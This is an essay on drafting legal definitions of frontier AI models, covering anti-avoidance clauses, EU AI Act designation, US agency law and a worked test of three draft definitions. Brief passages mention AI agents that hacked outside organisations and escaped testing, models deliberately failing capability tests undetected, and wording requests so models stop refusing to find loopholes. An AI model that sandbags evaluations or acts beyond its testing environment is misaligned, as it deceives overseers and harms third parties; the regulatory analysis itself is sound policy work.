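The following clause takes its purpose test, high threshold for abuse and advisory panel from British tax law. It also states a consequence, which the step transaction doctrine does not. The time periods in square brackets are only examples.

1. This section applies to an arrangement if the developer's conduct and records show that one of its main purposes was to keep a model, system or company outside a definition in this Act.
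2. It applies only if (a) the result has substantially the same listed capabilities as a model that the definition covers, and (b) the arrangement includes a step that nobody could reasonably regard as a sensible technical or commercial choice if this Act did not exist.
3. Models that the arrangement kept separate count as one model, trained with their combined compute. Compute that they share counts once. In any other case, this Act applies as if the developer had not taken the step described in paragraph 2(b).
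4. Building a less capable model, removing a listed capability or adopting a more efficient training method is not by itself such an arrangement. Training a model on the outputs of a covered model does not count as a more efficient method.
5. A developer may describe a planned arrangement to the agency in confidence. The agency must rule on it within [45 days]. A favourable ruling binds the agency as long as the facts, including the capabilities of the result, remain substantially as described.
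6. The agency must prove the facts in paragraphs 1 and 2, and must first obtain the opinion of an independent panel of engineers and lawyers within [30 days].
7. After the agency's decision, the developer must secure the models and report incidents at once, and perform its other duties within [60 days]. An appeal does not suspend the first two duties.
8. The agency may impose a penalty only if the developer knew that this section applied, concealed relevant facts or failed to perform its duties after the decision.

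The fourth paragraph is the safe harbour, which describes conduct that developers can rely on as lawful. Without it, any engineer who wrote "this keeps us under 10^26" in a budget would create evidence against the company, even if the company was just building a smaller model. Distillation is itself an efficient way to train, so if there were no exception for it, a developer could use the safe harbour to copy a covered model.

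A developer could request advance rulings on ten variants of a plan to find the one closest to the legal limit, and such requests might take up most of the time of an agency with a few dozen staff. A fee would help, as would a rule that each request must describe a plan the developer seriously intends to carry out. The agency should also publish its reasons, without names or technical secrets, since otherwise only the companies that ask will know how it interprets the clause.

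In the planned version, the memo satisfies the first paragraph, and the pair's ability to break into networks satisfies paragraph 2(a). The two-month delay satisfies 2(b), unless the company can show that it needed the time, for example to test the connection. The models then count as one, trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company becomes a frontier developer. In the unplanned version, the agency can't prove the purpose, so the clause doesn't apply.

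### What the clause would not catch

A bolder company could write the same memo, skip the delay and sell the connected models from the first day. It would have the improper purpose, but dividing work between two models is a sensible technical choice, so paragraph 2(b) would protect it. Deleting that paragraph would catch this company, but it would also expose every developer that knew about the threshold and chose a modular design partly for that reason. The agency would have to guess which reason had mattered. It is better to cover connected models explicitly, with an aggregation rule that doesn't depend on purpose. British VAT law made the same change for artificially split businesses.

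A careful company could avoid putting its purpose in writing. Purpose also leaves traces in budgets, messages and the timing of decisions, and employees may talk, but a few executives who agree on the plan in person will leave fewer traces. Cloud records might show that two training runs were connected, but not why. The legislature could require developers to keep their planning records for large training runs, though it can't make them write down their motives.

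The clause also misses dangerous systems that fall outside the definition without anyone arranging it. If a developer finds a method that produces a dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP, or if a criminal connects models sold by two unrelated companies, there is no arrangement to disregard. Nor does the clause cover avoidance that turns out to have an adequate technical reason.

The agency may also learn of an arrangement only after people have used the connected models to break into networks. It can then use paragraph 7 to limit further harm, but it can't recall weights the company has already published. If a model's weights will be public, the law can protect people in time only if its definition covers the model before release.

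## Powers to designate models and update the definition

A legislature can give a regulator two powers to cover dangerous models that happen to fall outside a definition. The first is to designate a particular model as covered, even if it doesn't meet the definition's numerical thresholds. The second is to change the definition itself, for instance by lowering a compute threshold. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission both powers, while California's SB 53 gives state officials neither.

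### How the EU scheme works

Suppose one developer plans to train a large model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but its methods are so poor that the model will be well behind the best models. Another developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a small model that nearly matches the best.

The large model is above the threshold in Article 51, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The developer can rebut this presumption by proving that it does not. The developer must first notify the European Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. That period can end before training begins, because the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before pretraining. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

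Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer may argue in the same notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It might submit test results or forecasts based on smaller versions of the model. The model is compared with the most advanced ones at that time, so an argument that would have failed in 2023 may succeed in 2026, but the developer must still cast manifest doubt on the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines also rule out the argument that safeguards make the model safe, since a developer with systemic-risk duties needs those safeguards anyway.

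The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so a developer cannot avoid them for a few months by filing weak arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the developer is told of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

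The small model is harder to find. It may already belong to the systemic-risk category, because Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But the guidelines base the duty to notify on compute figures, so its developer would probably not notify the Commission. The Commission would have to learn about the model from its own monitoring, from documents it requests, or from an alert by the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

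It could then designate the model under seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output
- test results, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The Commission must consider all seven criteria, but a model doesn't have to reach a set level on any of them. The European Commission's *Recital 111* bases the decision on an overall assessment. A low parameter count and low compute therefore do little to help the small model's developer avoid designation if tests show that the model is as capable as the best ones. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

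This flexibility also risks covering too much. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A mediocre model that sorts invoices for small firms could meet that criterion. Meeting it wouldn't by itself require designation, but the annex doesn't specify how much weight the criterion should carry.

If the Commission designates a model on these criteria, the developer has systemic-risk duties only from the day it learns of the decision. If the developer should have notified the Commission and didn't, the duties start from when the model met the condition, and the Commission can impose a fine. A developer can request reassessment six months after a designation under the annex, but only with new reasons. That prevents constant appeals, though six months is a long time for a small company if the Commission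 has made a mistake.

### Actual generality takes priority over the numbers

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a developer might try to stay outside that broader category. The guidelines usually treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. But the model's actual capabilities override this test, whether the model passes or fails it.

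| Model | Above 10^23 FLOP? | Listed type of output? | Competent at a wide range of tasks? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music generator that sings lyrics | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weather model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distilled assistant trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot controller that outputs only movements but can do most kinds of manual work | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

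The first two examples come from the guidelines, and the last two apply the same reasoning to invented models. A developer can't rely on stopping just below 10^23 FLOP or removing a type of output to avoid the definition. Most developers can still use the numbers to classify a model without a full assessment.

The Commission can also change this test quickly. It opened a consultation on 22 April 2025 and published the final guidelines on 18 July. It raised the draft's compute figure because the smaller models among its original examples were non-commercial research projects, which it considered unrepresentative. The trade-off is that the guidelines don't bind developers, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

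Neither the guidelines nor a designation can change the Act's basic definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion became important in October 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escaped from testing. If it doesn't, the legislature has to close the gap. A drafter should therefore check that the regulator's powers cover every definition the main one depends on.

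### A threshold the Commission can change but hasn't

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of an EU law under a power in that law. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the act by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much faster than passing a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lets it add benchmarks and other indicators. Article 52 lets it update the criteria for designating models.

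The official text of Article 51, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and there is no sign of a change since. Some websites reported designations in May 2026, but no Commission publication confirms them. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would show whether those reports are correct, but it does not seem to have published one.

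The threshold has lasted this long despite attention from governments, industry and the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. In November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Digital Omnibus had not raised the "outdated" figure (quoted in Euronews, 2025). By February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

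The Commission may have been right to wait, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026 and changing the threshold just beforehand would have disrupted developers' preparations. But the order of its priorities is worrying. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of notifications, whereas better criteria would help officials find capable models below it. Companies clearly have much more reason to lobby for a higher threshold than for better criteria.

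Designation also takes staff. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If tens of developers try to rebut the presumption at once, the unit will have less time to look for models like the small one in the example.

### The supercomputer controls

American export controls on supercomputers failed even though officials updated them. Between 1991 and 2000, the performance limit doubled about every 13 months. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Clinton administration had to keep raising it because ordinary commercial computers kept getting faster, and a fixed limit would have harmed the American computer industry.

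A 1997 law slowed these updates by requiring the president to wait 180 days before raising the limit for certain countries, so that Congress could review the change. President Clinton announced a higher limit in July 1999. In August, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose faster versions exceeded the old limit. The new limit for those countries did not take effect until January 2000.

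A faster procedure would have helped Apple, but it wouldn't have kept the controls effective, because buyers could still link uncontrolled computers into clusters. Lowering the limit enough to cover every useful component would have restricted ordinary office computers, so the government needed a different measure.

An agency needs the power to replace the measure a definition uses, as well as to change the threshold. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a California agency adjust only the compute thresholds in the definition. If a new training method had made compute a poor guide to capability, the agency could only have kept lowering the threshold, which would have brought more and more harmless models under the law.

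### What American law allows an agency to do

A federal agency normally has to change its rules through notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to them, publishes the final rule and usually waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months.

*Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives agencies' estimates of how long the whole process takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The average was 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. A compute threshold could therefore be badly out of date before it took effect. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a developer could match a given capability with a quarter of the compute after 1.5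 years and about 4% after 3.5 years.

Agencies can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". The Bureau of Industry and Security skipped the usual 30-day wait for part of its October 2023 chip rules. Another agency issued weekly limits on farm produce sales for decades without the full procedure, because it couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI agency could make a similar argument, but it would be safer for Congress to set a short procedure in the statute. For example, the statute could allow a new threshold to take effect immediately and require the agency to consider comments afterwards.

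Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A dispute over electric motors shows why this matters. A federal energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition didn't make clear which motors were small. In 2010 the department included motors of up to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small.

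The department won in 2011 because of *Chevron* deference, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court today would decide for itself which definition of a small motor was better, and would give the department's view weight only as far as it was persuasive. The department could still argue that Congress implicitly let it define the term by telling it to set the standards, but that argument would be weaker than its 2011 argument.

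Like the manufacturers, a developer could argue that a cheap but capable model isn't a "frontier" model, whatever the agency thinks. Congress can prevent this dispute by giving the agency explicit authority to define the term. The federal pesticide law does so for the word "pest", which includes any organism that the head of the agency "declares to be a pest". An AI statute could likewise cover any model or class of models that the agency "declares to be a frontier model".

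Even explicit authority may be too narrow. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for coverage. After ten years of using compute as the test, the agency adds a capability test to cover a new kind of model that needs little compute to train. A sceptical court might rule that Congress never clearly authorised this extension. The statute should therefore explicitly allow the agency to use capability tests and company size, and to cover models trained with little compute.

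Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This nondelegation doctrine is easy to satisfy. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, and it kept the lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Some justices would like a stricter one, so a statute with a clear purpose is safer than one that tells the agency to regulate "advanced AI" as it sees fit. (These limits apply to federal agencies, and state agencies answer to their own states' laws.)

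### California's annual review and a federal proposal

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's main definitions. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let developers determine before training whether the law applies to them. It can't change the definitions itself, so if it recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that autumn, the change will normally take effect in January 2028.

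The statute also directs the department to aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier". The department might therefore feel obliged to recommend leaving out an older model that can help someone make a pathogen, because that model is no longer at the frontier.

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the US Department of Commerce, consult companies and maintain a changing definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. The think tank worries that state, federal and European definitions will otherwise diverge, and cites Article 51(3) of the EU Act as an example of a law that allows updates.

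A common definition would be useful, but the example is less encouraging than it looks, because the Commission has not yet used that power to change its threshold. The proposal also needs a legal mechanism, since publishing a definition would not by itself make anyone follow it. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a federal regulation can adopt only a specified version of an outside standard. A statute can adopt future versions too, as Congress did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a regularly updated book of standards. Congress would have to refer to the center's definition in a statute in the same way.

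### Formulas, reviews and individual decisions

A legislature can update a definition by an automatic formula, by scheduled reviews or by designating models one at a time.

| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | When companies can lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic formula | Immediate | High, if they can calculate the result | While the legislature writes the formula |
| Scheduled review | Months or years | Known dates but uncertain results | Before every review |
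| Designation | Possibly weeks, once the regulator knows about the model | Low for capable models below the threshold | In every case |

A formula works well only while its assumptions hold. Suppose the compute threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and halves every nine months to keep up with better algorithms. After three years it will be 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every six months instead, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start will then take only 1.6 × 10^24, and the threshold will be four times too high.

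Companies can also manipulate a formula. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run so far, and the record is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, new models are covered above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A single run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and exempt new models trained with 10^26 FLOP. Few companies would pay for such a run for that purpose alone, but one that wanted the model anyway would get the exemption at no extra cost.

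Scheduled reviews let officials correct such mistakes. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) identifies three obstacles to updating: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that agencies will exceed their purpose, and agencies may lack expertise. It recommends fixed dates and procedures, enough staff, and a clause stating what future updates may cover. These measures address harmful updates, but an agency under pressure from companies may make no update at all. The statute should specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline.

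Designation is the best way to cover a single surprising model, because the agency doesn't have to rewrite the rule for everyone else. But it is also the method most open to favouritism. A company can lobby against its own designation and for its rival's, and outsiders may be unable to judge the decision if the evidence is secret. It helps if the agency publishes its reasons and is required to treat similar models alike.

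A legislature could also reverse the process and cover every new model above a low threshold until the agency clears it. American chemicals law works somewhat like this: the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances and must review anything not on the list before a company makes it. An AI agency wouldn't have to find dangerous models by itself, but a backlog would delay harmless ones, so this method suits a duty to test or report better than a ban on release.

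The methods work best in combination. A statute could say:

1. The agency may declare any model or class of models to be covered if it has a listed capability. It may use compute, capability tests, company size or any other measure that helps to identify such models.
2. By [1 March] each year, the agency must update the criteria or publish its reasons for keeping them. If it does neither, the compute threshold falls by [half].
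3. A new criterion applies to models whose training begins at least [90 days] after the agency publishes it. The agency may designate an earlier model individually.
4. Before designating a model, the agency must give the developer its evidence and [14 days] to reply. During that time, the developer must secure the model and report incidents.
5. The agency must publish its reasons, without dangerous technical details. It must reconsider a designation whenever the developer provides substantial new evidence, and remove any model that no longer has a listed capability.

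The automatic reduction in paragraph 2 would sometimes cover harmless models. The agency could avoid this by explaining by its deadline why the old threshold was still right, and a court could review that explanation. Companies that wanted to keep the old threshold would have a reason to help the agency meet the deadline.

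## Testing a draft before it becomes law: a worked example

A legislative office can test a definition as an engineer tests software, by running examples through it before anyone depends on it. *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, an essay by a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that laws may need such testing even more than AI systems do. Engineers can usually fix a faulty system quickly, but amending a statute can take years. The essay's author opposed SB 1047, but a bill's supporters have just as much reason to look for its faults.

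The office could follow seven steps:

1. State in one sentence the harm that the rule is meant to prevent.
2. List about ten systems, real or invented, and decide which of them the rule should cover.
3. Change each dangerous system so that it fails one criterion at a time. Ask whether it could still cause the harm, and what the change would cost the developer.
4. Divide each dangerous system by training stage, component, company and time, and check whether the definition still covers it.
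5. Run the harmless systems through the definition, and imagine an official who wants to cover them.
6. For each fact that the definition depends on, ask who could prove it, and when.
7. Revise the draft and run every system through it again.

The office should finish step 2 before anyone writes the definition. Otherwise, the drafters may persuade themselves that the systems their definition covers are the right ones.

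Step 7 includes the systems that the draft already classified correctly, because an amendment can break something that worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of the bill, records that the drafters had meant to remove the words "in 2024" from the definition of a covered model but had left them in. The words fixed the performance criterion at that year's level. Senator Wiener agreed to remove them, but they still appear in the text that the Senate passed in May, as quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Wiener may have changed his mind, or the words may have been left in by mistake again. Testing the definition on an invented model from 2027 would have shown the effect of the words immediately.

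### The harm and the test systems

Suppose a state wants developers to test dangerous AI systems before release, secure them and report incidents. The office states the harm as follows: "Someone uses an AI system to break into the computers of a hospital, power company or other essential service, and could not have done so without it."

The European Commission gives ten worked examples of its test for general-purpose models. Nine are models it considers outside the definition, and the other is an ordinary large language model. None involves a developer trying to avoid the definition, so the examples do little to show whether one could avoid it.

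Working through them also reveals a slip. The Commission's numerical test covers models that generate images from text, but the Commission treats a model that sharpens existing images as meeting the test because it "can generate images". The result is the same, since the Commission then exempts the model as too narrow, but a similar slip in a binding law could matter.

A better list includes systems designed to avoid the definition, and harmless systems that resemble dangerous ones. The figures below are illustrative and based on an assumed cost of $60 million for 10^26 operations.

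| System | Training compute and cost | Should the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large assistant | 4 × 10^26, $240 million | Yes |
| Efficient frontier model | 5 × 10^25, $30 million | Yes |
| Distilled model, trained on the large assistant's outputs | 3 × 10^24, $1.8 million | Yes |
| Product made of three language models, which can break into networks only together | 6 × 10^25 and $36 million each | Yes |
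| Code-only assistant, described as a programming tool | 3 × 10^26, $180 million | Yes |
| Two-part hacking kit, sold by two companies that secretly cooperate | 4 × 10^25 and $24 million each | Yes |
| Weather model | 2 × 10^26, $120 million | No |
| Start-up's large but weak language model | 1.5 × 10^26, $90 million | No |
| University's version of the start-up's model, fine-tuned to read medieval Latin | 10^21 added, $600 | No |
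| Travel company's customer-service model, fine-tuned from a foreign open model | 10^22 added, $6,000 | No |
| Security scanner with a small model inside, which tries common passwords | 10^21, $600 | No |

The efficient model is realistic, given what Kaplan disclosed about Anthropic's 2026 models. The travel company comes from Curl's *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025). Curl points out that Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer under California law.

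### Version 1

"A covered model is a general-purpose AI model that a developer trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million."

The final SB 1047 used the same pair of numbers, as did New York's RAISE Act until the legislature removed the cost figure in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

In step 3, the office finds an easy way to avoid meeting each criterion while still building a system that could break into a hospital's network. At the assumed price, a developer could train with 1.6 × 10^26 operations for $96 million, which is under the cost figure. It could avoid "general-purpose" by describing the model as a programming tool, as the maker of the code-only assistant does. It could stay under the compute figure by using an efficient training method or distillation.

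Step 4 reveals more gaps. The word "trained" might refer only to the original run, so a developer could pretrain with 9 × 10^25 operations and argue that later stages don't count. State laws such as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* rule out that argument. Version 1 also applies to each model separately, so it doesn't cover the three-model product or the kit.

Version 1 does well in step 5 because all five harmless systems fall outside it. But the weather model exceeds both thresholds and is excluded only because it isn't general-purpose. If the drafters deleted that term to cover the code-only assistant, the rule would cover the weather model too.

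Version 1 also does fairly well in step 6. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer can roughly estimate its compute one to three months before training, when it designs the model, and can estimate it reliably in the last two weeks before training. It knows the exact total when training ends, typically two to six months later. The cost is easier to dispute, because chip prices vary and large customers get discounts.

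### Version 2

"A covered model is an AI model that (a) is general-purpose and was trained using more than 10^26 operations, or (b) can break into a computer network. The training of a model includes the training of every related model."

The drafters have removed the cost criterion, made capability an alternative to compute, and combined the compute used in related training runs. The new definition covers the efficient model, the distilled model and the code-only assistant, because each can break into a network by itself. It also covers the three-model product, whose models took 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total to train. It still misses the kit, because neither half can break into a network by itself and training both took only 8 × 10^25 operations.

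The results for the harmless systems are much worse. The start-up's model is now covered because only the cost criterion had kept it out. The university's model is "related" to the start-up's, so the start-up's 1.5 × 10^26 operations count toward the university's total, even though the university spent only $600. The travel company may have the same problem. The scanner can break into a network if the owner never changed the factory password, so it meets the literal wording of criterion (b).

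One possible fix is to add a revenue test like the one in the state laws. It would exempt the start-up and perhaps the university, but not a large travel company. It would also exempt the efficient frontier model if a start-up without revenue had built it.

Curl suggests counting all the compute behind a model but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exempt the university and the travel company but probably not the start-up. It would also exempt a bank that fine-tuned an open model to attack its rivals. A rule about this harm would be better if it depended on what the modification did rather than on the company's main business.

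The deeper problem, in step 6, is that nothing requires the developer to test the efficient model, even though criterion (b) covers it in theory. The state may not hear of the model until after an attack. Separately, the travel company can't add up the compute behind a foreign model if the maker keeps the figure secret. As Curl notes, Alibaba did not disclose the figure for Qwen, so regulators wouldn't know it either.

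### Version 3

The drafters now define the covered systems by capability and use training compute only to decide who bears the burden of proof. A general system trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. The drafters also add a power to designate dangerous systems below that threshold and a narrow anti-avoidance clause for arrangements like the kit.

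These additions give officials more power, so step 5 matters more. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* describes a hypothetical faulty software update that does $400 million of damage. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million, but it also covered other harms "of comparable severity", and an ambitious prosecutor would use those words to bring a case. Version 3 therefore has no catch-all for "similar capabilities".

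The office found another fault by imagining an official who wanted the definition to cover the start-up's weak model. An early draft of Version 3 let testers use any "tools equivalent to those available to users". The official could connect the weak model to the large assistant, call the assistant a tool and show that the pair could break into a network. Even the weather model would qualify this way, so the drafters barred testers from using AI models from outside the system.

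The results for all three versions are as follows:

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large assistant | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient frontier model | Wrongly missed | Covered | Covered |
| Distilled model | Wrongly missed | Covered | Covered |
| Three-model product | Wrongly missed | Covered | Covered |
| Code-only assistant | Wrongly missed, if a court accepts the description | Covered | Covered |
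| Two-part kit | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Covered, if the agency can prove the plan |
| Weather model | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Start-up's weak model | Outside | Wrongly covered | Outside, once the start-up rebuts the presumption |
| University's model | Outside | Wrongly covered | Outside |
| Travel company's model | Outside | Wrongly covered, if the base model exceeds 10^26 | Outside, unless the company's own changes are dangerous |
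| Security scanner | Outside | Wrongly covered | Outside |

Under Version 3, the start-up still has to run tests that Version 1 would not have required. That is reasonable for a company that has just spent $90 million on training, provided the tests are short.

### The final clause

The figures in square brackets are illustrations.

1. A covered system is an AI model, or a group of components that count as one system, that has the listed capability.
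2. The listed capability is breaking into a computer network protected to [the agency's published standard], from start to finish, without a human expert's help during the attempt.
3. A system has the listed capability if a skilled team could bring it out by spending no more than [$100,000] on modifying and running the system. The team must switch off the safeguards and use tools equivalent to those available to users, but no AI model from outside the system.
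4. This paragraph applies to a system that can perform a wide range of tasks in words or code, whatever its developer designed or marketed it for. The law presumes that the system has the listed capability if (a) its training took more than [10^25] operations, or (b) its developer knowingly trained it largely on the outputs of a covered system. The developer may rebut the presumption with test results, for example by showing that the system is worse at breaking into networks than one the agency has cleared.
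5. The count in paragraph 4 includes every stage of training, the training of any earlier weights used to build the system, and the generation of non-public training data, whoever did the work. Shared computing power counts once.
6. Components count as one system if a person, together with its affiliates, supplies them for use together or sets them up to work together.
7. The duties fall on the person who trained the model or, if only a combination has the listed capability, on the person who supplied or set up the combination. A person who modifies someone else's model takes on the duties only if (a) the changes give it the listed capability, or (b) all changes since its first release have used more than [a third] as much computing power as the original training.
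8. The agency may designate a system if evidence shows that it has the listed capability. It must give the developer that evidence and [14 days] to reply, and the developer may appeal to a court. In the meantime, the developer must secure the system and report incidents.
9. The agency may disregard a step in an arrangement if it proves that (a) one of the arrangement's main purposes was to keep a system outside this section, (b) nobody could reasonably regard the step as a sensible technical or commercial choice if this section did not exist, and (c) the result still has the listed capability. Building a weaker or more efficient system, or removing the listed capability, is not by itself such an arrangement.
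10. This section applies to every system that a person supplies or uses in the state after [date], whenever its developer trained it.

Each of these phrases answers a particular way of avoiding the rule:

| Words in the clause | Avoidance they answer |
|---|---|
| "could bring it out by spending no more than" | Testing carelessly, or hiding an ability that users can restore |
| "switch off the safeguards" | Relying on a filter that users can get round |
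| "in words or code, whatever its developer designed or marketed it for" | Renaming a general model or restricting its output |
| "presumes" and "more than [10^25] operations" | Training efficiently and then declining to test |
| "trained it largely on the outputs of a covered system" | Distillation |
| "every stage", "earlier weights" and "non-public training data" | Moving compute into work that the law doesn't count |
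| "whoever did the work" | Having another company do part of the training |
| "together with its affiliates" | Putting the components in sister companies |
| "supplies them for use together or sets them up to work together" | Dividing a product into models that are each harmless alone |
| "all changes since its first release" | Passing a model through several companies that each change it a little |
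| "may designate" | Staying below every number |
| "disregard a step in an arrangement" | Hiding joint supply behind a company that only seems independent |
| "whenever its developer trained it" | Finishing the training before the law takes effect |

Other words protect harmless systems. The security standard in paragraph 2 excludes the scanner, and "a wide range of tasks" keeps the presumption from applying to the weather model. The limits in paragraph 7 protect the university and the travel company. "Knowingly" protects a developer who collected text from the internet without realising that a covered system had written much of it. The last sentence of paragraph 9 is a safe harbour for ordinary engineering.

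### Finding cases that the drafters missed

Version 3 does well partly because the drafters used the same list of systems to revise it. A fairer test would use new systems suggested by people who took no part in the drafting, such as a model developer's engineers, a defence lawyer and a prosecutor.

The office could also use AI models to look for gaps. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules where people had found loopholes and the authorities had later closed them. They removed the corrections and trained a fairly small open model to score as high as it could under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan worked, they added a rule against it and continued.

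The model rediscovered loopholes behind 61% of the historical corrections. One plan for cheap flights included booking a ticket to somewhere beyond the traveller's real destination, skipping the last leg and carrying only hand luggage, since a checked suitcase would continue to the final stop. The plan matched nine of the ten changes that airlines had made to their terms.

The original loopholes were public, so the model may have read about some of them. But it also found 52% of the loopholes that Liu and colleagues had planted in invented worlds, so prior reading can't explain all of its results. Another AI model simulated the consequences and judged the matches, though human reviewers agreed with 93 of a sample of 100 judgements. The experiment shows that a model can suggest loopholes, but not that every suggestion would work in court, so Liu and colleagues want experts to check the suggestions.

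An office wouldn't need to train a model, because collecting many plans from the untrained model recovered 54% of the corrections. The office could give a model the draft, ask it to help a company sell the most capable product with the fewest duties, and add the plausible plans to the test list. The wording of the request matters, because models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked directly for loopholes, but hardly ever when they asked the models to get a high score.

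This ability may be fairly new. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) suggested that models at the time might not reliably find serious flaws in law. But it set the harder task of finding flaws that could cause immediate disruption, like the dual-citizenship rule that caused a political crisis in Australia in 2017.

The experiment is also relevant to step 7. Liu and colleagues ran the cycle of loopholes and corrections for 100 rounds. Many corrections addressed only the wording, so later plans often used the same trick in language that fitted the new rules. Adding "a programming tool is a general-purpose model" to Version 1 would have the same flaw, because the developer could rename the product a "software engineer". The words "whatever its developer designed or marketed it for" address the trick itself.

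### What still gets through

Even after these revisions, Version 3 has gaps:

- A developer may build a dangerous system with 8 × 10^24 operations and no distillation. The clause covers it, but no presumption applies, so the agency has to find it.
- Unconnected people may publish harmless components that a criminal combines.
- A system may need $150,000 of work before it can break into a network. A foreign intelligence service would happily pay that.
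- A model may deliberately fail its tests in a way that the testers don't detect.
- The duties may fall on a foreign developer that the state can't reach, while local companies sell products built on its open model. The state could make the first large local supplier responsible, but that might bring back the travel company's problem.
- Two companies may agree on a plan like the kit without leaving any evidence of its purpose.
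- A system may help someone make a pathogen but be useless for hacking. The harm sentence leaves this out on purpose, so the legislature needs a second listed capability and a second set of test systems.

### Signs of avoidance after enactment

Once the law is in force, the agency can look for signs that developers are avoiding it. It should start collecting figures beforehand so that it can compare before and after, as Onji could with earlier sales data in a study of Japanese companies. It also needs figures on models below the threshold, so the legislature could require a one-page declaration for any general model trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations.

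A cluster of models just below the threshold is the easiest sign to measure. Suppose the agency sorts declared compute into four ranges, each with an upper limit 25% above its lower one:

| Declared compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 6.4 to 8 × 10^24 | 6 |
| 8 to 10 × 10^24 | 11 |
| 10 to 12.5 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 12.5 to 15.6 × 10^24 | 6 |

Without a threshold at 10^25, we would expect about six models in each range. About five developers appear to have reduced their compute, or the compute they declared, to stay below the threshold. Ordinary measurement errors would move models in both directions.

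The agency then has to test some of those 11 models. If they are clearly weaker than the models above the threshold, their developers may have built less dangerous systems. If they are just as capable, the threshold is in the wrong place or people are finding ways around it. Anthropic's 2026 models don't cluster just below the threshold. Many of those below 10^26 used "considerably less", according to a company statement quoted by backslashN, as one would expect if better methods were the reason.

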